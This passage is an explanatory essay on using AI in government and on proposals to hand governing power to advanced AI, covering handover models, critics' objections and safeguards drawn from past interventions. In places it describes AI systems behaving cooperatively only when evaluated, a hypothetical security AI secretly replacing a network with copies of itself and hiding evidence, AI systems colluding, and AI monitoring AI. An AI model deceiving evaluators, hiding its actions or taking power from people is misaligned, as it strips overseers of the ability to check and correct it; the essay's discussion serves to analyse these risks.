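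The more serious difficulty is that no society has ever run with almost no human work, so researchers can't check the simulated behaviour against real behaviour, as they could with the response to a tax cut. Agreement among the AI agents adds little evidence if they all run on one model, just as agreement among the welfare systems added little because they had copied one another's fraud labels. The plan's best protection is introducing the policies in phases, because officials could compare the results of each phase with the forecast before starting the next.

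An accompanying essay, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), takes a less mechanical approach. It evaluates eleven policies on four separate criteria: effects on people's agency and democratic power, effects on welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. This separation makes it harder to overlook a loss of political power when incomes rise. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, which is developing the technology that would cause the disruption. However, the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says its pieces are not Google's official view.

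### What governments use AI for now

Governments mostly use AI to help officials read, draft and monitor, and they leave the choice of policy to people. In Britain, the government's AI unit, i.AI, builds tools for civil servants. *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* (Padfield, 2025) describes tools that extract the main points from long documents, sort responses to public consultations and detect early problems in carrying out a policy. In South Africa, the president's policy staff explored possible uses of AI at a workshop with Google, according to Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab.

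UNRIC, the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe, writes in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?* that AI is beginning to reshape every stage of policymaking, from identifying a problem to judging whether a policy worked. That may be true, but using AI to summarize evidence for a minister is very different from using it to set tax rates.

Modest tools can still repeat some of the failures of ambitious ones. A consultation tool may miss the one comment that matters, as Berliner warned, and it covers only the people who responded, who may have more time or stronger opinions than everyone else. But officials have the original responses, so they can read a random sample and compare it with the summary. If a department no longer had staff with time to do this, it would lose its easiest way of catching the tool's errors.

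## Proposals to hand government to advanced AI

Officials who use AI to summarize a consultation can still overrule the AI. A handover would deliberately give up that power by transferring governing decisions to advanced AI. People who build advanced AI argued about the idea in public throughout autumn 2026. Some expected AI to start designing its own successors within months and doubted that anyone could control what came next.

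In his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguished two views that critics often confuse. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even at humanity's expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think those interests may be best served by giving control to aligned AI, which reliably pursues the goals people intended. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big AI companies accepts some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies. Teslo had just moved to San Francisco, so these figures are best read as an impression.

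### Five models, from guardian to God

Alexander offers five models of handover. Parekh places them in this order, on a scale that starts with human rule:

1. Kemalist AI
2. President Claude
3. Parliament of Angels
4. Night Watchman
5. God

Most of the names have political associations. Kemalism is the secular ideology of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded modern Turkey. Turkish officers who saw themselves as its guardians removed several elected governments they thought had strayed from it. An AI in the officers' role would presumably leave everyday politics to people and step in when they broke certain basic rules. A president has wider duties but holds an office that others can limit. A parliament suggests several AI systems that have to agree.

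In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little except protect people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI that did this job may even so come late in the order because of the power it would need. To stop anyone on Earth from releasing an engineered virus, for example, it would have to be stronger than every government.

The fifth model places almost no limits on the AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander says that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Such an AI might choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

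People could also lose control without formally giving any up. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. Suppose an agency puts a superintelligent system in charge of its computer security. Officials still make every decision, but the system could replace the whole network with copies of itself and hide the evidence, so the agency has to trust it not to. Both kinds of handover are matters of degree, and people may hand over trust long before they hand over decisions.

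Detailed plans are rare. Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* specifies what people would delegate to AI systems: strategic decisions, the management of outside risks and nearly all the work of building successor systems. It recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than this work requires, and only if they are not secretly scheming against people.

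### The state as a service provider

One argument for handover is based on the view that the state is a service provider. A government pays pensions, inspects restaurants, maintains roads and rules on planning applications. If an AI can do each job better and more cheaply than officials, citizens seem to lose nothing by letting it, and once it does all of them, a human government has little left to do.

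This leaves out how a society decides which services to provide and who bears the burden. Most of the families Thursz traced in Washington liked their new homes better than their old ones, but that did not settle whether the city should have cleared their district. Unlike dissatisfied customers, those families also could not change providers.

Redwood Research gives a different argument, which doesn't require AI to be a good ruler. As AI becomes more capable, people who refuse to defer to it fall further behind those who defer. A government that takes six months over a decision may be unable to compete with one whose AI takes a day. On this view, people will hand over more and more decisions anyway, so they should work out how to do so safely.

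### Self-government as an objection

Teslo mainly objects that even the happy version leaves people with no say in where their civilization is going. They would live comfortably, but it is hard to see what democracy would mean, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. She also asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, as Alexander's fifth model requires.

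In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Zhou rejects the idea that an AI could be aligned with humanity at all. Some AI theorists have proposed giving an AI the goal of doing what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Zhou replies that nobody has a single will of that kind, because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills. Zhou objects to any permanent settlement among these wills ("I do not consent") because it would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

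The claim about competing wills proves less than Zhou wants, because human governments also rule over people who disagree. The word "permanent" matters more. The side that loses an election can win the next one, but after a complete handover the losers would have to persuade the AI.

On 25 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, rejected handing control to AI. Axios had reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied in a post that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he added that the case against autocracy applies unchanged to government by AI.

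Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task. He is willing to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish, though he would limit how freely it builds its own successors. This distinction is a reply to the service-provider argument, since a city could automate every bus without letting software choose the routes. It is less useful against a gradual transfer of trust, because officials who no longer understand the bus network may have to accept whatever routes the software proposes.

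Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's essays and other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was a 2023 company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubts had full corporate approval.

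Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would have to begin by asking the public whether to build AI systems like Claude at all, which nobody has done. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. This criticism applies whatever Amodei privately believes.

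### What the critics would do instead

Mowshowitz also dislikes the idea of handing government to AI, but he thinks its opponents have no workable plan except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks the other alternatives he has seen either involve something worse or would not last long.

Mowshowitz's main example is a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would keep ahead of misaligned ones and stop them from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but notes that it needs a cap on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

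Such arrangements might not last. Suppose ten developers agree to keep people in charge, and each has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that at least one breaks it is 40% in the first year and 92% within five years.

But a safe handover faces the same difficulty. While one developer is checking that its AI is aligned, any of the other nine could give power to a system that isn't. Handover may therefore need an enforceable agreement as much as human control does, at least until the chosen AI is strong enough to enforce one itself. Mowshowitz is right that his opponents' plans are unstable, but this favors handover less than it seems to.

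The case for handing government to AI depends largely on whether anyone can still stop the development of superintelligence. One AI developer told Teslo that he did not want a handover but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that it was now unstoppable. Anyone who thinks governments could slow or stop its development has less reason to choose between a collapse of human control and rule by AI.

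### Whether the AI would know enough

The case for handing government to an AI can be stated as four premises: the AI would know enough to govern well, it would have the right goal, it would notice its errors, and people would accept the result. The historical record bears on each premise differently.

An AI would have some advantage over earlier planners in what it could know, because it could consult everyone. In a country of 250 million adults, talking to each for half an hour would take 125 million hours, or a year's work for 62,500 human interviewers. The same number of AI copies, working around the clock, could finish in about 12 weeks. Portland's planners scored whole tracts on nine measures partly because they couldn't listen to every household.

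Greater intelligence would also help an AI compute a plan, detect false reports and estimate how people might react. It would help much less with facts that don't exist until people make choices, which is the obstacle to planning that held up best in the calculation debate.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that prediction can't replace participation, however capable the AI. All the data on how much people save, how many children they have or why they start businesses come from societies governed by people. Nobody has observed how people behave under a superintelligence, so it would have no record of this to learn from. The number of possible reactions also grows exponentially with the number of groups. If 100 groups can each respond in just two ways, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The usual shortcut is to treat most groups' behavior as fixed, but then the forecast fails when those groups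 adapt.

These limits also apply to human governments, which have introduced new institutions without knowing how people would respond. A planner would not have to examine every combination, because most groups' choices have little effect on most others. The argument counts against any planner that commits a whole society to a policy based on one forecast, so it applies less to an AI that first tries its policy in a single town than to a ministry that does not.

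### Whether its goal would be right

Good intentions would have prevented some of the damage in the historical cases. If officials used clearance to remove Black residents, as many people believed at the time, an AI that cared equally about everyone would have had no reason to do the same.

Other harm came from policies whose aims were easy to defend, such as the cost limits and admission rules that concentrated poverty in public housing. A more intelligent planner might have foreseen that harm.

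Neither intelligence nor goodwill can settle how much one person's loss should count against another's gain. Clearing the hypothetical district of East was justified under a rule that counted every dollar equally, but not under one that put the poorest first. A benevolent AI would still have to pick a rule whenever no plan did well under all of them. Some choices also allow no compromise, such as whether a city takes a home without the owner's consent.

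An AI could also change what people want. Trivedi and colleagues warn that when a system shapes people's preferences, satisfying those preferences no longer shows that the system has served the people. Suppose an AI moves the residents of an old district into towers, and ten years later 80% say they are content. The AI may have correctly predicted what they would come to like, or they may have got used to the towers. Their children would have nothing to compare the towers with. Human planners face the same ambiguity, but an AI that talks to everyone every day would have far more influence over how residents answer.

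### Whether it would notice its errors

An AI also has an advantage over human planners because it has no salary or promotion to protect. Chinese officials who reported poor harvests in 1959 risked their positions, and Dutch managers who admitted that parents owed nothing would have made a savings target harder to meet. If an AI wanted to know the true harvest, its copies in each county could report it.

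Training can create a different incentive, however. Developers reward systems for behaviour that evaluators approve of, and a capable system can learn to behave well when it expects to be evaluated and not otherwise. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which language models appeared cooperative under evaluation while pursuing other aims. An inspector who sees only what such a system reveals is in much the same position as Mao's inspectors at a staged harvest. An AI with good intentions would not pose this problem, but people would first have to confirm that its intentions were good.

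An honest AI could still fail to see a mistake. The bank whose forecasts made borrowers default had accurate data and no reason to doubt its model. Researchers learned the effects of urban renewal partly by comparing cities that had more of it with cities that had less. If one AI governed everywhere, it would have to leave some places outside its plans to get a similar comparison. It could run experiments, but it would choose which questions to ask.

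The best objection to Trivedi and colleagues, which they discuss themselves, is that one well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones. Separate systems can collude, deadlock or cut corners to outcompete one another, and each adds a point of failure. They answer that this compares an ideal single system with a poorly understood group. A real single system would still have to deal with people and institutions that react to it. If its goals were slightly wrong, no competitor or independent check would limit the damage.

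They are right about the lack of a check, but adding more systems provides one only if the systems fail differently. Suppose three AIs each miss 1% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss about one error in a million. But if half of the errors each one misses are also missed by the other two, perhaps because they learned from the same data, all three will miss about 5,000 in a million. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes the more promising version, in which diverse models from different companies monitor one another.

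People could provide a more independent check, but they may lose the ability to do so. Trivedi and colleagues cite a finding that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps. They also imagine radiologists who train with AI and gradually stop catching the errors it misses. Zhou already notices Claude's style in conference talks, videos and emails. If citizens used the governing AI to think through their complaints against it, even a million complaints might contain few points missing from its own analysis.

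### Whether anyone could take power back

Most of the historical programmes ended because someone outside them had the power to end them. Congress stopped funding urban renewal, and a royal commission investigated Robodebt. Handing government to an AI could remove that outside power even if the AI never resisted. A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions in place is necessary for taking power back but probably not enough, because institutions that make no real decisions will wither.

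A rough calculation shows what a way back is worth. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI would govern better than people, by 10 points a year, and a 10% chance that it would govern worse, by 40. Keeping human institutions in working order costs a point a year. If the AI governs badly, people notice and take power back after five years. Over a century, the totals are:

| | AI governs well | AI governs badly | Average |
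|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent handover | +1,000 | −4,000 | +500 |
| Reversible handover | +900 | −205 | about +790 |

The reversible handover is better on average unless the chance of bad government is below about 2.6%. Even if people took fifty years to notice bad government, the reversible handover would still average 605. Greater intelligence and better intentions in the AI make it less likely that people will need to reverse the handover, but they do not make it reversible.

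Supporters of a permanent handover can reply that a way back is dangerous too. A faction might use it to seize power from an AI that was governing well, and someone who fears war or extinction under human rule may therefore value permanence. In the example, this danger would subtract further points from the option of keeping a way back. The average falls to 500 if the danger and the institutions together subtract a little over four points a year.

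The most important estimate is the chance that the AI would govern badly. People would have to judge this before giving up power, relying on tests of an AI that had never governed anything. The 10% here is invented, but according to Teslo, many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. People who believe that should want very strong evidence before making a handover permanent.

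### Whether people would accept the result

Williams writes that handing government to AI is very unpopular with the public. In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) mentions a poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-kept pets of AI. But few people would agree to be a pet, and many might accept an AI that paid their pensions on time and answered their calls. In DeepMind's money-sharing game, most players voted for a rule the AI had designed over rules designed by people.

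Those players had tried both rules and could have chosen the other one. Voting to accept a permanent ruler is different because it would also bind people not yet born and, if the handover covered the whole world, leave dissenters nowhere to go. Families who disliked school busing could move to another district, which weakened the policy but also showed officials how strongly people felt.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that government cannot work unless people accept it. People obey courts and trade in markets partly because they consider the procedures fair, and when they no longer think so, they resist or find ways around the rules. On this view, an AI could predict every reaction correctly and still fail if people had no recognized way to challenge its decisions. Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a limit on what a planner may do, which no gain in efficiency can outweigh.

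The practical part of this argument is weaker against the fifth of Alexander's models than against the first, because a powerful enough AI might govern without much cooperation. The moral part doesn't depend on whether resistance would succeed, but it will not persuade everyone. The developer who spoke to Teslo thought rule by AI was bad but much better than everyone dying, and someone who sees only those two outcomes will accept illegitimate rule to survive.

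Apart from their role in consent, open procedures let people contribute facts that only they have, as Robodebt's claimants tried to do by sending in old payslips. An AI government could hold hearings for everyone and would probably listen more patiently than most officials. But if the AI alone decided what to do afterwards, its hearings would give residents no more power than the hearings agencies held before clearing neighbourhoods.

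## Safeguards taken from interventions that worked

Urban renewal, the Great Leap Forward and Robodebt are well known because they did so much harm. To learn how often plans for whole populations fail, and which features make them fail, we also need to look at plans that worked.

### Whether the critics chose their failures

The political scientist David Laitin made this objection to *Seeing Like a State* in a 1999 review. He called the book "a product of undisciplined history", because a writer who can pick from every country and century will always find cases that fit. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, admired the book but asked why Scott opened with German forests that decayed rather than English farms, where systematic experiments with crop rotation had produced lasting high yields. *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets* adds the example of the Green Revolution,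 in which the agronomist Norman Borlaug's new wheat varieties greatly increased harvests in poor countries. It argues that Scott should have criticized authoritarianism instead. *Book Review* (2017) notes that even modern timber plantations seem to do well.

Suppose governments carry out 1,000 plans that simplify society and 1,000 that rely on local knowledge, and 50 of each end in disaster. A historian who studies only the 50 disasters in the first group will find simplification in every one, although those plans failed no more often than the others.

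Scott can reply that he blamed a combination of four conditions, not simplification alone. That makes his claim more plausible but doesn't test it. Studying only successes doesn't test what caused them either, so a feature they share is only a possible explanation. It becomes more convincing if a similar plan lacked that feature and failed.

### Smallpox

In 1967 smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed about two million. That year the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered.

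The goal of eradicating smallpox was unusually easy to check, because the disease causes a distinctive rash and has no animal host. If thorough searches found no cases in a country, the country was free of the disease. But in 1967 governments reported only about 131,000 cases, roughly 1% of the true number. The campaign therefore paid people to report cases and sent searchers from house to house. In northern India, the searchers found thousands of patients whom officials had not known about.

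India recorded 188,000 smallpox cases and 31,000 deaths in 1974, partly because reporting had improved. If officials had been judged on reported cases, they would have had a reason to stop searching. Henderson's teams kept searching, and India's last case came in May 1975.

The smallpox campaign also changed its method after a local team improvised. If each patient infects five others, mass vaccination has to protect more than four-fifths of the population to stop the disease. In eastern Nigeria in 1966, William Foege's team had too little vaccine for that, so they found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. Transmission stopped there with less than half the population vaccinated, and the approach spread to other countries.

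People were not always free to refuse vaccination. The historian Paul Greenough documented vaccinators in South Asia forcing their way into homes and holding people down. Refusing the vaccine endangered others, so force was better justified here than in slum clearance, but nobody knows whether the campaign needed it.

The same organization had started a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned the global goal in 1969. That campaign relied heavily on spraying homes with insecticide under standard procedures, and mosquitoes became resistant. The comparison supports the case for local adaptation, though malaria was also harder to eradicate because it had no vaccine and people can carry it without visible symptoms.

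### Progresa

Mexico's Progresa programme, which began in 1997, paid poor mothers if their children attended school and the family went to health check-ups. The government couldn't reach every village at once, so it used the delay to run an experiment. It randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, and the other 186 joined about a year and a half later.

The economist Paul Schultz found that the payments raised enrolment by 14.8 percentage points among girls who had just finished primary school, and by 6.5 points among boys. The effect was small in primary school, where most children were already enrolled. An early study found no improvement in test scores, so although enrolment was a goal that could be checked, it was an imperfect measure of learning.

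Families could refuse Progresa's cash without any other penalty, but the programme allowed little local adaptation. Officials in the capital chose families with a statistical formula, partly because local politicians had used earlier anti-poverty programmes to buy votes. Some villagers thought the formula had unfairly left out their neighbours. Progresa's success therefore supports legibility as well as testing, and it suggests that local control is less essential when the benefit is cash, which families can adapt to their own needs.

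### Piecemeal reform

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that governments should attack the worst problems one at a time instead of redesigning society to match an ideal. People agree that hunger is bad more easily than they agree on what a perfect society would be. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought that rulers carrying out a total plan would have to silence objections, and would then stop hearing about their mistakes. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) connects Scott's criticism of high modernism with Popper's earlier warning.

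Popper's piecemeal reforms could be substantial, and his examples included health insurance and educational reform. An AI planner could follow his advice if it were limited to one named problem and had to publish a forecast before acting. Officials could then compare the forecast with what happened.

Randomization weakens one of Popper's arguments. If a planner assigns ten policies independently across several hundred towns, it can estimate the effect of each one even if all ten begin together. Some reforms also fail unless everyone adopts them at once. Sweden could not move drivers to the right-hand side of the road a few at a time, so it switched the whole country on one day in 1967.

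Popper's approach also offers little guidance on where a society should be heading. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that besides averting catastrophe, people must decide which transformations they want from AGI. After considering the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes "a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope" and asks how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing. These conditions are a safer goal for a planner than flourishing itself, because people who have good health or spare time can still decide what to do with it.

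A planner can completely eliminate a particular evil without imposing a whole way of life. The writer Kevin Kelly, who prefers "protopia", a future of small improvements, warns in *Protopia* (2026) that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison". That is a good reason not to optimize a whole society for one value. Kelly also says that a world without problems would be stagnant, but it is hard to see what anyone lost when smallpox disappeared.

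### Steps that a planner can undo

Scott advised planners to take small steps, favour changes that can be undone, expect surprises and leave room for people to improve on the plan. These rules address gaps in a planner's knowledge, including facts the planner never thought to collect. The rules are brief for a book of more than 400 pages. In *High Modernism made our world*, Farrell considers the lack of a compelling alternative to be Scott's biggest weakness. He points out that hardly anyone, peasants included, wants to give up what large states and markets provide.

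The rules become more useful when they limit what a planner may do. An AI system could be allowed to change a bus timetable by itself, but need a vote before it demolished a building or deleted the only copy of a record. Its operators could cap the share of the population that any untested policy reaches, and rehearse switching the policy off. The cap would have to apply to all copies of the system combined, because otherwise a thousand copies could each apply the same policy to a small group and together exceed it.

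Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date helps only if renewal takes real effort. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A stronger rule would end an AI system's authority unless a legislature voted to extend it after an independent review.

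The main drawback of these safeguards is delay. Smallpox was killing two million people a year, so waiting one more year to begin the campaign would have done far more harm than most of the mistakes the wait might have prevented.

### Randomized pilots

A randomized pilot shows whether a policy caused a change and, unlike past data, records how people react to the policy itself. It could also test an AI planner's simulations. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin built a model of Mexican families using data from villages without Progresa payments, then compared its forecasts with what happened in villages that received them. The model forecast the effects reasonably well, so they used it to look for a better payment schedule at a similar cost. An AI system could be required to pass the same kind of test, with someone else withholding the results until it had submitted its forecast.

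The results of a pilot may still not hold for a national programme. In Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues gave randomly chosen schools extra teachers on short contracts. Test scores rose where a charity ran the scheme but not where the government did. The people who will run the full programme therefore need to run the pilot too.

Scale can also change how people respond. In the hypothetical district of Riverside, five new minority households caused nobody to leave, but fifteen set off departures across the whole district, so a pilot with five would have given planners false reassurance. Planners can reduce this risk by randomizing whole neighbourhoods or towns, but that requires many more people and still misses effects on national wages or prices.

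An intervention's benefits can also take years to appear. An AI planner that had to choose within a year would have dropped Moving to Opportunity, so the agreement that authorizes a pilot should set the length of the follow-up.

### A limit on losses for each group

To stop a planner from raising an average at the expense of a few people, officials can have it maximize the average gain only among plans that keep every group's loss within a limit L:

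maximize Σ n_k g_k, subject to g_k ≥ −L for every group k

Here n_k is the number of households in group k, and g_k is their average gain. Suppose a city compares two plans:

| | 500 owners | 300 private tenants | 200 public tenants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +$2,000 | +$500 | −$1,500 | +$850 |
| Plan B | +$800 | +$400 | −$100 | +$500 |

With a single score, the planner chooses A. If no group may lose more than $200, it chooses B, at an average cost of $350 per household. But if the city can tax each owner $520 and give each public tenant $1,300, A also meets the limit, and its average is still $850. The limit therefore gives the planner a reason to consider compensation as well as a different plan.

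Machine learning offers some evidence that such limits work. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained models to reduce errors in whichever group had the most, instead of average error. With an adjustment that stopped the models from memorizing their training examples, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points, and average accuracy stayed high. But classifying images and sentences is much easier than forecasting losses from a housing plan.

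The limit protects only the groups that someone has listed, and effects on small groups are hard to measure. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $10,000 and a pilot compares 500 households with 500 others. The margin of error is about $1,240. For a group with only ten households on each side, it is about $8,770, so a loss of $2,000 would probably go undetected. Checking more groups also creates more false alarms. With 100 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99% even if the plan harms nobody.

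An AI system could interview members of small groups to find losses that the statistics miss. But it shouldn't choose the groups itself, because it could then hide those losses by grouping people who lost with people who gained.

### Appeal and exit

Appeals can correct the errors that a group average hides. They work only if people know a decision affected them and if someone else has the power to reverse it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. They found that North Carolina had made its AI systems visible to the state before giving residents a way to challenge them. The state's rules direct agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly create no enforceable right. The procedures for challenging and correcting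 a decision are still advisory.

A 2024 memorandum required federal agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its 2025 replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that public lists of AI systems could build trust in a government before it has given anyone real protection, though they present this as a risk that still needs testing.

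Even a good appeals process will miss most errors. In 2022 American patients appealed about one in ten refusals of care by private Medicare plans, according to the health research organization KFF, and insurers reversed more than four-fifths of the refusals that were appealed. If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, gets 2,000 wrong, and one in ten of the people affected by those errors appeals, counting successful appeals would give an error rate of at most 2%, when the true rate is 20%. Checking 400 decisions at random would find about 80 errors, or 20%. An AI system's decisions should therefore be subject to random checks as well as appeals, and a high error rate in either should automatically stop further decisions.

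The reviewer must also be willing to question the rule itself. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the highest administrative court was unwilling to do this for years.

When an appeal fails, leaving may be the only protection. DeLong repeats Scott's finding that Tanzanian villagers made the government's resettlement less destructive by running away, smuggling and dragging their feet. An AI system could be required to keep an alternative open, such as a human caseworker, and report how many people chose it. But leaving protects rich people better than poor people, and it can defeat a plan that needs everyone to take part, such as school busing.

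### Several centres of decision

Dividing authority guards against one planner making the same error everywhere. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems successfully, some for centuries. She found that larger systems worked best with several overlapping centres of authority, and identified eight principles that long-lasting systems tended to follow. For example, most people affected by a rule could help change it, and the monitors answered to the users.

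*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that AI depends on. In a data trust, for instance, a trustee controls pooled data on behalf of the people it describes. If a city's AI planner needed data from several trusts, each could refuse a use that harmed its members. But a few companies and governments control most of the computing power, and some participants may use shared resources without contributing. Garrido-Merchán also lists "openwashing", in which developers call a system open while keeping the important parts closed.

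Ostrom began with communities that had lasted, so the selection problem applies here too. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found her principles well supported. Most of the evidence concerns natural resources, though, and villagers can see an overgrazed pasture more easily than a bias in an AI model.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents rather than as one mind. The agents would make decisions independently only if they had different data, developers and budgets, and the power to say no.

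That power can itself preserve segregation. Many American suburbs ban apartments or require large plots, a practice called exclusionary zoning because it keeps out people who can't afford a large house. The economist Matthew Resseger compared neighbouring blocks on opposite sides of zoning boundaries in Massachusetts. Where apartments were allowed, the Black share of residents was more than three percentage points higher and the Hispanic share nearly six points higher. An AI planner that needed every suburb's consent would leave this pattern in place, much as white opposition blocked public housing sites in Philadelphia.

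A higher authority can overrule such vetoes, but doing so may take decades. Residents of Mount Laurel, New Jersey, challenged the town's zoning in 1971, and the state's highest court ruled in 1975 that towns must allow their fair share of affordable housing. Families first moved into the resulting homes in 2000. Douglas Massey and colleagues found that the development did not raise local crime or taxes or lower nearby house values, though opponents had feared it would.

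Residents therefore need a strong say over what a planner does to their own homes and a weaker one over who may live nearby. These can overlap, because a new tower can both flood a neighbour's cellar and bring in new neighbours. Someone outside the district, other than the planner whose project is at stake, has to judge whether residents are objecting to the damage or to the newcomers.

### Emergencies

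In February 1972 a pilgrim brought smallpox back to Yugoslavia. If each patient infects five others and each round takes two weeks, one case leads to 625 new ones in the fourth round, after eight weeks. The government imposed quarantines and vaccinated about 18 million people. The outbreak ended in under two months, with 175 cases and 35 deaths. More people would have died if the government had first held a long consultation or run a pilot in one town.

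An AI planner would need some freedom to act quickly in an emergency. A legislature could agree in advance on a short list of permitted measures and let them lapse after a few weeks. Somebody other than the AI should declare the emergency, because the AI could otherwise escape every other safeguard by declaring one.

Urgent interventions can sometimes be tested too. During the Ebola epidemic in Guinea in 2015, researchers borrowed the smallpox method of vaccinating the people around each patient. They randomly assigned each of these groups to be vaccinated either immediately or three weeks later. From ten days after assignment, nobody in the immediate groups developed Ebola, compared with 16 people in the delayed groups. Once the early results were clear, the researchers offered the vaccine immediately to everyone in new groups.
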